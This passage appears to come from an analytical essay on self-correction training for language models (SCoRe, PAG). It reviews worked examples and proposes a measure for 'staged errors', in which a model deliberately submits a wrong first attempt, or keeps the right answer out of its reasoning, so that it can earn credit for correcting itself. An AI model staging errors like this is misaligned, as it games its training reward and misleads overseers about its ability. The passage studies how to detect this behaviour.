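A model can also reach the right answer through plainly wrong reasoning. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a polynomial has distinct integer roots, a leading coefficient of 2 and a constant term of 66. The task is to find the smallest possible absolute value of the second coefficient, which is twice the sum of the roots, ignoring the sign. SCoRe's first answer was 2 and its second was 14, which is correct, so the exchange counts as a repair.

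The roots have to multiply to 33 or −33. The second attempt includes three sets of roots, and two of them don't meet this condition. One of these is −11, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The model gives their sum as −11, but it is 1. If the model had added correctly, its method would have given 2 again, the answer it was supposed to be correcting.

Other examples do look like real repairs. Asked to count the even and odd digits of a number, the model first wrote a program that failed on negative numbers because it treated the minus sign as a digit. The second version fixed this by removing the sign and changed nothing else. The fix doesn't show whether the model detected the fault or just wrote a better program the second time. SCoRe's instruction is to output only the final solution, so the model doesn't explain what was wrong. In PAG, the model writes an explanation before each revision, which readers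 can also check.

The first attempt is the most useful place to look for staged errors. Ding and colleagues' model worked out the right option and then submitted a different one. A designer could measure how often the reasoning in wrong first attempts contains the right answer, and compare that rate with the original model's. An increase would be strong evidence of staging, but a low rate would be weaker evidence against it, because a model can also learn to make an error early in its reasoning and never write down the right answer.
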